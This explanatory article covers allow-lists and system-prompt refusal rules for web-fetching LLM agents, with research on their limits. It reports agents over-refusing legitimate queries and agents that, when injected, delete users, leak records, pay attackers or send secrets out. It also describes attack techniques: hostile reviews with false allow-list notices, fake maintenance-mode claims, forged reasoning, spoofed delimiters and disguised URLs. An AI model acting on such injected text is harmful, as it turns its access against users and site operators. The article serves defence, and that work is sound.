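# URL allow-lists and system-prompt restrictions for language-model agents that fetch web addresses

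## How a language model comes to request a URL, and what can go wrong

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs on the model's behalf. One common tool fetches web addresses (URLs). The model names an address, the software requests it, and the model receives the response. Agents use such tools to look up prices, read documentation and summarise web pages. However, an attacker who can influence what the model writes can also influence what the software requests. Developers try to limit this risk by restricting the addresses an agent may request, usually with an allow-list, which permits the listed addresses and forbids all others. Some developers write the list into the model's instructions, while others build it into the software or network around the model.

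### A concert-ticket assistant

A small concert website might have a chat assistant that answers questions about events and tickets. This example is based on TicketOracle, a test application built for *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) to study how attackers steer agents towards internal addresses.

The public part of the ticket site consists of the chat page and the event pages, which list each concert's date, venue and price, along with reviews that anyone may post. The private part is an administrative service that returns user records, including phone numbers and postal addresses, and can create or delete users and events. It listens only on 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. A stranger who types that address into a browser reaches their own computer, not the site's. The service relies on this alone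 for protection and requires no password.

The assistant has a single tool, `fetch_event_data`. It takes a URL, sends an HTTP GET request (the kind a browser sends to load a page) and returns the body of the response, cut to a fixed length. Despite the tool's name, nothing in its code restricts it to fetching event data.

### One question, step by step

When a visitor asks what the Metallica concert costs, the site's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next output. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The rest is a description of the tool, the earlier conversation and the visitor's new question.

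From this the model produces a tool call, a piece of structured output that names `fetch_event_data` and gives the address of the Metallica page as its argument. The call is only text and does not itself send a request. Software on the ticket site's server reads the call and sends the request. In TicketOracle, the model ran elsewhere, behind a commercial gateway called OpenRouter. The event page comes back as structured data, the software adds the data to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This time it writes a sentence with the price, which the visitor sees.

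The model could also have written a second tool call at that point, and the software would have carried it out in the same way. The loop ends only when the model writes an answer instead of a call, so one harmless question can lead to several requests, and text in the first response can influence the second request.

The arrangement is weak because the model chooses the address but the server sends the request. Everything in the model's context influences its choice, including text that strangers wrote, and the server sends the request with all the access its place on the network gives it. Unless someone adds a check between the two, the server contacts whatever address the model writes.

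### Reaching inward and leaking outward

Suppose an attacker gets the model to write the address of the administrative service's list of users. The attacker cannot reach that list directly, but the server can, because 127.0.0.1 refers to the machine making the request. The assistant receives the records as an ordinary tool result and summarises them in its reply. Making a server send a request to a place the attacker cannot reach directly is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

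SSRF is far older than language models. GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a server that retrieves a URL without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination, and lists 6,723 recorded vulnerabilities of this type. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an existing flaw rather than creating one. The problem also occurs outside test applications. A July 2026 advisory, republished by the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL, concerns meta-ads-mcp, software that offers advertising functions to models as tools. Its image-upload function fetched any image address it received.

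A fetching tool can change data as well as read it. In TicketOracle, the administrative service deletes a user when it receives a GET request for the right address with the user's name attached. An attacker can find such an address without inside knowledge. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian assume only that the attacker can guess conventional paths, as SSRF attackers ordinarily must.

The second harm is exfiltration, the movement of private data out to an attacker. A URL can carry data, typically after a question mark at its end, and the receiving site commonly records the full address in its logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a web page to get the model to request an address on the attacker's server that contains something private, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. The attacker then reads the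 value in the server's logs. On the ticket site, a visitor might have given the assistant an email address earlier in the conversation, and a hostile review might contain an instruction to load a picture from an outside site with that email address in the link. The picture need not exist, because the request itself delivers the data. OpenAI points out that the request can happen in the background while an image or a link preview loads, so the visitor may notice nothing.

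The two harms call for different checks. To stop a request from reaching internal systems, a defender has to check its destination. A leak may go to an ordinary public web server, so the defender also has to check what the URL contains and who can read it on arrival. Blocking every internal address would protect the ticket site's user records but not the visitor's email.

### The confused deputy, and who gives it orders

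The ticket assistant is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. The assistant's authority is the server's place on the network, which it needs to do its job. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian chose SSRF for their experiments because it shows this mechanism clearly. In every scenario, the attacker supplied the complete target URL and the model only had to relay it. Their tests therefore show whether a model will pass on a hostile address, but not whether it could work one out from a vaguer request.

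The trick is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model act against its developer's or user's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, here through the chat page. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in data that the model retrieves. For example, an attacker posts a review of the Metallica concert on the ticket site containing a hidden instruction. Days later, another user asks what people thought of the show, the assistant fetches the reviews, and the instruction enters the context with them, where the model may act on it.

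*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no right to direct the agent, but the agent can still follow instructions in the source's text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to applications that put developers' instructions and third parties' data in one natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between them.

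The attacker's route also affects what the attack can gain. An attacker who injects a prompt directly sees the assistant's reply, including any user records in it. If the prompt is planted in a review, the reply goes to an innocent visitor instead. In the demonstration that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian present, the administrators' addresses and phone numbers appear on the screen of a person who had asked only about the concert. An attacker who wanted that data would still need a way to collect it, such as a second request that sends the records out inside the URL. A deletion needs no second step, because the damage is complete once the server has sent the request.

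### Injected text on the open web

The planted review was made in a laboratory, but people also write prompt injections outside laboratories, though mostly for other purposes. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They covered 1.2 billion URLs and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They then checked the matches with a partly manual procedure to exclude pages that merely discuss prompt injection, which left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

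Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of those pages, or about eight in every million URLs examined. The figure is a lower bound because the search could find only known phrasings in plain text, and it missed pages behind logins, injections inside images, and sites that show hostile text only to AI visitors. About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human reader because they were in page metadata, code comments, or text too small or faint to see.

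These injections have less sinister aims than the method suggests. The largest group, 8,894 injections, tries to disrupt automated readers, mostly by telling them to produce nonsense. Another 4,093 try to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, and 3,096 try to expose bots. Only 13 ask for secrets or for the system prompt. A small category of 598 injections, on 41 pages, bears directly on agents that fetch URLs. These are honeypots, which tell the reader to contact an outside address or do something else that reveals it is a machine. To catch bots, the site owners rely on a model requesting an address because a web page told it to, and a data thief needs the same behaviour.

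The ticket site's weak point is text from its visitors. Comments and similar contributions account for only 220 of the 12,075 injections found in Common Crawl (1.8%), but they appear on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, more than a quarter. The share of hosts is larger because site operators who inject text tend to put it on many pages at once, while commenters leave injections one at a time.

Most of these injections fail. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of them in four page formats and asked for a summary, the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, about 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Format mattered because converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden, and a review in a database never had such markup. In six runs the model identified the injection and followed it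 anyway. None of the models had tools, so the experiment measured changes in what they wrote, not in what an agent would request.

There are signs that malicious injections are becoming more common and more serious in intent. Google also scanned Common Crawl and saw them rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it judged most of them unsophisticated and found only a few that aimed at stealing data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm Forcepoint found a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents that can make payments. Zscaler found a site posing as the documentation of a Python library. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the page contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key from the attacker, and 4 of the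 26 models that Zscaler tested in its own sandbox made the payment. That rate is far higher than in the summarisation tests, and the test is closer to the present problem because the models could act, but it covered only one page and one test agent.

### Three places for a restriction

A bad address can be stopped at three points between the model's context and the request. A developer can tell the model in the system prompt which addresses are permitted and instruct it to refuse the rest. A check in the tool's code can inspect the URL in each tool call and block the request if the URL is not permitted. Network rules can also restrict egress, the traffic that leaves the system on which the agent runs, so that a forbidden request fails even after the software has sent it.

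Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use "allow-list" for the list in their protected system prompt, for the permitted destinations they recommend in application code, and for the trusted destinations in network rules. The list in the prompt is a prompt-level restriction, which exists only as text in the context and which the model itself must apply. The lists in code and on the network are enforced restrictions, which software applies to the tool call or to the traffic regardless of what the model has read.

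TicketOracle's allow-list was part of the system prompt, and the function that fetched pages would request any address it received. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list "catches out-of-pattern URLs before the model's reasoning can act on them", but no component of TicketOracle did this. In the test with planted reviews, one of the seven models fetched an address that was not on the list. The hostile review had claimed that the developers had extended the list. Such a claim can work on a model because the model takes its rules from text, whereas a check in code would have kept using the original list.

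Anyone assessing a product whose documentation promises a URL allow-list can start by assuming that the model has already written a forbidden address into a tool call. If the list exists only in the prompt, the server sends the request.

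## Allow-lists and refusal rules written into the system prompt

Restricting the ticket assistant through its system prompt requires no change to the code or the network. A prompt that lists the permitted addresses and tells the model to refuse all others is often called "hardened".

### The three parts of a hardened prompt

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian hardened TicketOracle with a list of permitted URL patterns, a list of valid event identifiers, and an instruction to answer anything outside them with a refusal token, a fixed word that stands for "no". For the ticket site, the addition might look like this:

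```
Permitted addresses:
  https://tickets.example/events/{event-id}
  https://tickets.example/events/{event-id}/reviews
Valid event-ids: metallica, bjork, radiohead
If a request needs any other address or event-id,
reply only with REFUSE and do not call fetch_event_data.
```

The patterns fix the site and the format of the address but leave a blank for the event, which the model may fill only with a listed identifier. Without the list, the model would have to infer whether `metallica-vip` is a concert, and it might generate a plausible identifier for a show the site does not sell. The prompt must be updated for every new concert, and for a site with thousands of events, the list would take up much of the context. Software could instead store the identifiers and look them up before each request.

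The refusal instruction covers any URL that does not match the allow-list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest using the same method for other tools. For example, an assistant that writes database queries could return the token when a request would delete records.

### What the model must do, and what the token does not do

The rule can stop a bad request only if the model recognizes that it applies. This is easy when a visitor pastes in a strange address and harder when the request resembles the assistant's normal work. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant instructed to write sales emails and nothing else. A user who could not cancel an Apple TV subscription asked it for a "cold email" to Tim Cook. GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote the email.

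The model then has to read the address correctly, mainly by finding the part that names the server. It has to compare that part with the permitted patterns, and the event name with the identifiers. A program would do this character by character, but a language model produces a likely continuation of the text, which usually but not always matches the result of that comparison. Finally, the model has to decline without making the tool call.

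The software that executes tool calls treats the word REFUSE as ordinary text, so the server is protected only when the model makes no tool call, whatever it writes. If the model writes REFUSE together with a tool call, the software still sends the request. If the model fetches the address first and writes REFUSE after seeing the response, the request has already gone out and any deletion it triggered has already happened.

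A developer can enforce the refusal token by adding code that searches each output for it and discards any tool call that comes with it. This blocks the fetch when the model outputs both the token and a tool call, but not when the model misclassifies a forbidden address as permitted, because it then outputs no token. To catch that error, the code would have to check the address itself, and it would then no longer need the token. Refusal tokens remain useful for other purposes, such as showing visitors a standard message or counting how often the assistant refuses.

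The system prompt's authority has a similar limit. A language model learns from training examples to give the system prompt precedence, so this precedence can fail by accident as well as under attack. Mu and colleagues point out that nobody programs it into the model. Developers often compare it to the privileges of an administrator's account, but an operating system enforces those privileges.

### How well models stay within their scope

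Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured accidental failures in *OffTopicEval*, which tested whether models refuse requests outside an assigned role. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and another for hotel bookings. Each prompt set out permitted and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation, and a fixed refusal sentence, which served much the same purpose as a refusal token. Every assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 outside it. The outside questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so the bank assistant might get one about virology.

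Lei and colleagues then had a model rewrite each outside question to look like part of the assistant's work, for instance by presenting the exam answers as categories in a form. They also told it to add pressure not to refuse, such as a claim that refusals would break an audit. Only the plain questions therefore test ordinary rule-following, because the disguised ones are already a mild form of attack. The table gives English results for eight of the 26 models.

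| Model | Accepted, in scope | Refused, plain out-of-scope | Refused, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

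The best models of 2025 refused nearly all the plain questions, and two of them did almost as well on the disguised ones. Other models differed so much that a developer could not assume a prompt written for one would work with another. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the plain exam questions, perhaps because they looked harmless, yet refused most of the disguised versions. GPT-4o mini was too strict, refusing about a third of the questions it was supposed to answer, which would lose customers for a ticket site.

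Lei and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer an out-of-scope question if they had already answered one. Whenever a model answered a disguised question, they asked it a new out-of-scope question in the same conversation. Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had refused 69% of the disguised questions but refused only 3% of the follow-ups. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 93% to 29%. The earlier answer stays in the context, where it may serve as an example to follow. If the same happens with URL rules, one forbidden fetch early in a chat would weaken the rule for the rest of the chat.

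The wording of the prompt also mattered. Lei and colleagues added the prompt's eight sections one at a time. With only the description, role and permitted behaviour, Mistral refused 23% of disguised questions. Adding the forbidden behaviour raised this to 31%, the rules on resisting manipulation to 72%, and the fixed refusal sentence to 84%. Adding the remaining examples and summary lowered it to 77%. Mistral accepted 91% of legitimate questions with the shortest prompt and 72% with the longest. The sections were always added in the same order, so their separate effects are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a list of permitted addresses would be much less effective without an explicit refusal rule.

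For some models, a reminder placed after the user's message was even more effective. It directed the model back to the system prompt and required it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected 43% of legitimate questions. Although the model still makes the decision, a required "Yes" is also a better signal for software than a refusal token, because a program can hold back every tool call until the word appears. If the model omits the word, the request stops.

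These assistants had no tools, and the test concerned topics rather than URLs. A URL rule is more precise than "banking questions only", so it should be easier to follow. But an agent must apply it to every tool call, including those that follow a long page of retrieved text.

### More rules and longer contexts

A real system prompt rarely contains only a URL rule. The ticket assistant may also have instructions about refunds, tone, competitors and the language of its replies. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in the system prompts they collected from two public platforms for custom assistants.

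To see how rules interact, researchers took the prompt of a text adventure game and added between one and 20 if-then rules, each telling the model to output certain text under a certain condition. An instruction to output a refusal token has the same form. The researchers triggered each rule in turn with a prepared message, and a run passed only if the model handled every rule correctly. The messages contained no attacks or conflicting instructions. Across 100 runs at each setting, the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20.

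This scoring understates how often a model follows any single rule. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a five-rule run with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a 20-rule run with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A 5% pass rate at 20 rules would correspond to about 86% compliance with each rule. The model would then break each rule about one time in seven, which may be tolerable for customer service but probably not for a rule that protects user records.

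Mu and colleagues also wrote a more realistic test with 14 edited prompts from real assistants. In one part, 239 handwritten messages either fitted the system prompt or conflicted with it, without technical tricks. GPT-4o responded correctly to 65% of them and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, to 83%. In another part, they filled the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to see whether the model would start doing that task instead. GPT-4o kept to its system prompt 55% of the time and o3-mini 82%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The difficulty with long, distracting contexts is still relevant to agents, because each page they fetch makes the context longer.

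Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. It seemed to help in Mu and colleagues' tests, but most of the Qwen-3 models that Lei and colleagues ran in a "thinking" mode refused fewer out-of-scope questions than their ordinary counterparts. Asking a model to check and edit its own answer also gave mixed results. When Mu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, its score on the distracting conversations rose from 62% to 70%, but its score on another set of rule-following tests fell from 55% to 51%. Further training on realistic examples of obeyed and broken rules raised both scores above 80%, but only developers who can retrain their model have that option.

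Some developers leave the decision to a second model that screens messages. Retrieved text can affect that model too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports tests in which screening models changed their verdicts when retrieved documents were in the context. Instructing the models to ignore the documents made verdicts more consistent for all five models that screened answers but only three of those that screened users' requests, and the improvement was limited.

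### Reading a disguised address

An allow-list in the prompt also depends on the model reading URLs correctly, and attackers have long written addresses that mislead human readers. The server's name ends at the first single slash, and it belongs to whoever registered its right-hand end. The address `tickets.example.concert-info.test` therefore belongs to whoever registered `concert-info.test`, despite the familiar name at the front. The owner also chooses the text after the slash, so reassuring words there are not evidence of who runs the site.

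*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such disguises work on language models. The researchers took known malicious websites from public blocklists and added misleading text to the subdomain (the part in front of the registered name), the path or the parameters. This produced 61,845 addresses in ten scenarios, including a concert information service. In each test, an agent received a short message recommending the link and had to rate the risk. Across the scenarios, the 12 models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses. In the concert scenario, GPT-4o accepted 18%, DeepSeek-V3.1 92% and GPT-4o mini 97%.

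Addresses that contained a recommendation, such as a phrase calling the site popular, succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for those that imitated a well-known domain. Kong and colleagues suggest that models have been exposed to enough genuine addresses of famous sites to detect that an imitation is unusual. An allow-list might help against recommendation phrases, which match nothing on it, but an imitation of the permitted site contains the text that the model checks for.

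The overall figures warrant some caution. If a set of disguises fooled a model in 10% of attempts or fewer in a scenario, Kong and colleagues had other models rewrite the disguises up to ten times to make them more effective. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has the lowest final score, accepted an average of 14% of addresses before the rewriting and 33% after. The test messages also presented the links as trustworthy. For example, the concert message described its link as the official ticketing website. The agent's instructions gave no advice on reading URLs and told it to assess risk with a personality model and a police interrogation technique. Most of the models tested were also old by 2026.

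More importantly, none of the agents had an allow-list. They had to decide whether an unfamiliar site was dangerous, which is much harder than checking whether an address belongs to `tickets.example`. The acceptance rates therefore don't measure how often hardened prompts fail, but they do show that models can misjudge addresses when nobody has injected an instruction.

Training can reduce such errors. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 280 labelled addresses and used it as a filter. Half of the addresses were variants of the disguises from the shopping scenario, and the other half were normal. The share of malicious addresses it accepted fell from 100% to 14% in the concert scenario and to 1% or less in five others, but it still accepted 61% in the music scenario and 70% in the weather scenario. A developer who already knows which sites the agent needs can check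 addresses more dependably with a few lines of code.

### What the prompt is good for, and why OWASP warns against relying on it

Prompt-level rules are still worth writing. They take little effort to write, work with any model that accepts a system prompt, and take effect as soon as the developer saves them. They also handle paraphrase. If a visitor asks about "the metal band at the stadium", a program can't match the phrase against a list of identifiers, but a model can connect it with the Metallica concert. If the model finds no match, it can say so politely and suggest other events. A list in the prompt also keeps the agent from trying addresses that a check in code would block anyway.

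Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call prompt-level defence a guardrail, not a security boundary, because its reliability depends on how each model applies an instruction to hostile input. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common security flaws many developers use, includes system-prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. It similarly advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Checks on what a user may access should run outside the model, where they produce the same result every time and an auditor can inspect them.

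System prompts leak often enough that Mu and colleagues could use two public collections of them, extracted from assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store. They also replayed attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an access code and try to break one another's defences. In attacks meant to extract the code, o3-mini withheld it in 95% of cases, GPT-4o in 91% and DeepSeek V3 in 31%. Even a 95% rate is poor protection for a password if an attacker can keep trying.

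The hardened ticket prompt contains no password, but a leak could still help an attacker by disclosing the tool's name, the accepted patterns and the refusal word. If the developer had listed forbidden addresses instead of using an allow-list, a leak would also reveal where the administrative service is. The hostile review in TicketOracle used the tool's name and the refusal word, which a real attacker would have to guess or get the assistant to reveal.

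## Why injected text can override a refusal rule

The attackers' review in TicketOracle only added a few sentences to the text the model read, leaving the system prompt and the code unchanged. For one model, Llama 3.3, that was enough to defeat the refusal rule. The cause is how the rule and the review reach the model.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model runs, software turns its context into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On the ticket site, the developer's allow-list comes first, then the visitor's question, then the reviews the assistant has fetched. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call this "context flattening" in *Silent Egress*. Reserved tokens called role markers show where each part begins and whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model has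 to learn what they mean.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a word has the same embedding in a developer's rule as in a stranger's review. The embeddings then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every position with a weighted sum of information from the sequence so far. At the position where the model is about to write a tool call, this sum has two parts:

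```
update = sum of (weight × information) over trusted positions
       + sum of (weight × information) over untrusted positions
```

Training can teach a model to give an injected instruction very little weight, but the model still has to use reviews to tell a visitor what people thought of the show. The text of a stranger's review therefore contributes to the numbers from which the model computes its next action.

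### A probability and a check

A model's output is a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process until the answer or tool call is complete. The chance that the assistant requests a forbidden address *u* is therefore a conditional probability:

```
P(call to u | system prompt, question, reviews)
```

Any text in the model's context can change the probability of its next token. A refusal rule in the system prompt lowers the probability that the model fetches a forbidden address, and a hostile review can raise it again. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the review can still change which token that is.

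A check in the tool's code depends on much less:

```
permit(u, stored list) = yes or no
```

The attacker may influence *u*, but the review is not an input to this function, so its wording cannot change the result for a given address. The check can still be wrong, for example if it has a bug in how it parses addresses.

### How a model infers who is speaking

Role markers are supposed to identify a review as data. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of this internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took messages that real users had written and labelled them as tool output. In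 all four models tested, the style of the text outweighed its label. The probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%, and tool output never exceeded 20%.

Simply stating that a command came from the user had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. They scored each template by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. Templates stating that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by score. In 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the score was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The score also predicted success among templates that made the same claim, so the claim alone does not explain the pattern.

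The probe also classified tokens less strongly as system text the later they appeared in the context, and adding more system markers did not change this. A very long list of event names could therefore weaken a refusal rule placed after it. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

### Four ways past the rule

The TicketOracle review used a false notice that the allow-list now included the administrative address. The notice leaves the rule against fetching unlisted addresses in place, unlike an instruction to ignore the rule. A model that believes the notice fetches the forbidden address because it thinks the address is now listed.

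Stronger wording does not solve this. A developer might write that the assistant must never fetch an unlisted address, but after the notice the address no longer counts as unlisted. Stating that the list cannot change during a conversation would be more useful, but that statement is also text in the context, and an attacker can write a notice that revises it. Llama 3.3 followed the false notice more often with the hardened prompt than without it. The reason is unclear, and the test was small, but a notice about an allow-list may be more convincing when the context already contains an allow-list.

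An attacker can also claim the authority to go beyond the list without changing it. In one of Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's demonstrations, the attacker wrote in the chat that the site's engineers had put the assistant into a maintenance mode with access to every address. The assistant, which had no allow-list in that test, then deleted a user. The hardened prompt stopped such messages when the attacker typed them into the chat.

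Ye and colleagues studied a subtler form of claimed authority, in which the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning. Models that reason before they answer learn to act on their conclusions, and they treated the forged reasoning the same way. The attack worked about as well when the justification was absurd, such as permission based on the colour of the user's shirt. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgeries in a neutral style without changing the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the models were evidently responding to the style.

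The forbidden request can also look like part of the user's task. Lan and colleagues tested an agent that a user had asked to summarise a web page. They put an instruction in the page's metadata to test the connection before replying, and this "test" sent a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. The agent complied in about 89% of 480 runs, though it used a small model and its system prompt contained no rule against outside addresses. Such an instruction doesn't openly contradict the user's request, and the user still gets a summary.

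Finally, a request that the rule doesn't cover can go out even if the model obeys the rule perfectly. The sample prompt for the ticket site forbids calling `fetch_event_data` for an unlisted address, but it doesn't restrict addresses in the assistant's reply. If a hostile review gets the model to include an image from an outside site, the visitor's browser may request the image without any tool call. The same problem arises if the developer adds a second tool without extending the rule to it.

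### Marking untrusted text

The simplest remedy is to make the boundary more visible. A developer places retrieved text between delimiters, such as opening and closing tags, and tells the model to treat that text as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C says that such marking can make injection harder. He warns against relying on filters for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

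If the delimiters are ordinary text, an attacker can write the closing tag inside a review and continue as though the data had ended. Software can prevent this by removing the tag from retrieved text or by using reserved tokens that visitors cannot enter. But an attacker may still succeed with tokens that only resemble the delimiters. *SecOPD* (2026) includes a test in which the attacker uses tokens whose embeddings are close to those of the real delimiters. Filtering out the exact delimiters would not catch these.

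Even with genuine delimiters, a model can still follow injected instructions. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six small models on examples that contained no attacks, using special tokens around instructions and data and a prompt explaining which was which. Injected instructions still succeeded about 15% of the time on two sets of tests and about 45% on two others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

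### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Developers can also train models to rank instructions by source. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy, which gives system messages priority over user messages and user messages priority over tool results. They trained models to ignore lower-priority instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones and to follow the rest. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

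Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. The model starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest priority. At each step, *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that the next role's instructions permit:

```
new B = B ∩ C    if at least one response remains
new B = B        otherwise
```

On the ticket site, the developer's allow-list rules out every response that fetches an unlisted address. The visitor's question then narrows the remaining responses to those that answer it. If a review contains an instruction to fetch from the administrative service, none of those responses can satisfy the instruction, so the model ignores it.

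The formula works only if the model knows which role gave each instruction, and a false notice interferes with this. If the model treats the notice in the review as part of the developer's allow-list, it can apply the hierarchy correctly and still fetch the forbidden address. If the formula is read literally, the model should also follow an instruction in a review that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one, so the formula doesn't close gaps in the wording of the refusal rule.

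Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to keep following the instruction hierarchy when attacked. Each exercise contained a high-priority rule that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote a conflicting message, tested it on GPT-5 Mini and revised it based on the result. Other exercises contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so GPT-5 Mini could not score well by refusing everything.

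The training improved average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections against agents, and from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. General quality fell slightly, with GPT-5 Mini's win rate against the older model o1 on chat answers dropping from 71% to 66%. Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the untrusted text helped the original model, but it did little for the retrained model and sometimes made it less robust.

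*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) aims to improve training examples by pairing two text-processing instructions and running a program for each, which produces both the response to prefer and the response to avoid.

Researchers disagree about what models learn from such training. Ye and colleagues distinguish between recognizing a web page as data and recognizing a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. A model that recognizes the page as data should also resist new attacks, but one that relies on familiar patterns may fail when the wording changes. As evidence that current models mostly recognize attacks, they report that ordinary injections rarely worked on most of the models they tested, but adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. They add that a model that treats every upload request as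 suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user.

Guo and colleagues' results count somewhat against this view, because their model also improved on attacks and tasks absent from its training, including fake system messages. Ye and colleagues tested the original GPT-5 Mini but not the retrained version, so it is unclear whether the retrained model would resist forged reasoning.

### Giving instructions and data different embeddings

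Zverev and colleagues changed the model itself. In their method, ASIDE, the software labels text as instruction or data according to its source. It then rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, changing each successive pair of numbers (a, b) to (−b, a). The word "fetch" in the system prompt therefore has a different embedding from "fetch" in a review, even before the first layer. A visitor cannot change the label by writing a delimiter, because the software does not take the label from the text.

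The researchers fine-tuned the same six models with this change, again without attack examples. They measured separation by placing an unrelated request in either the instruction or the data and checking whether the model carried it out only when it appeared in the instruction. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the versions with delimiters. On the two easier sets of injection tests, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%. On the two harder sets, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

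A further experiment supports the explanation. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected text ordinary embeddings again and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often. Many injections still succeeded with the rotated embeddings, even though a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the start of processing. A model can therefore represent the distinction internally and still fail to act on it, and these models had not been trained to resist injections. The tests covered single exchanges with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, whereas an agent may read many tool results in one task.

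Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with safety training and with controls outside the model. Research on the model's internal structure continues. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, proposes learned gates on attention.

### Rare failures and the lack of a guarantee

David C doubts that any of these methods can solve the problem completely. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects data. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark in advance which part is the command and which is a value, so the database never runs the value as a command. A language model has no such separation, so he calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He advises using safeguards outside the model to limit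 what the system can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Pant and colleagues try to turn this doubt into a proof. They consider an observer who sees one of the model's internal states and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

```
½ × (1 − TV)
```

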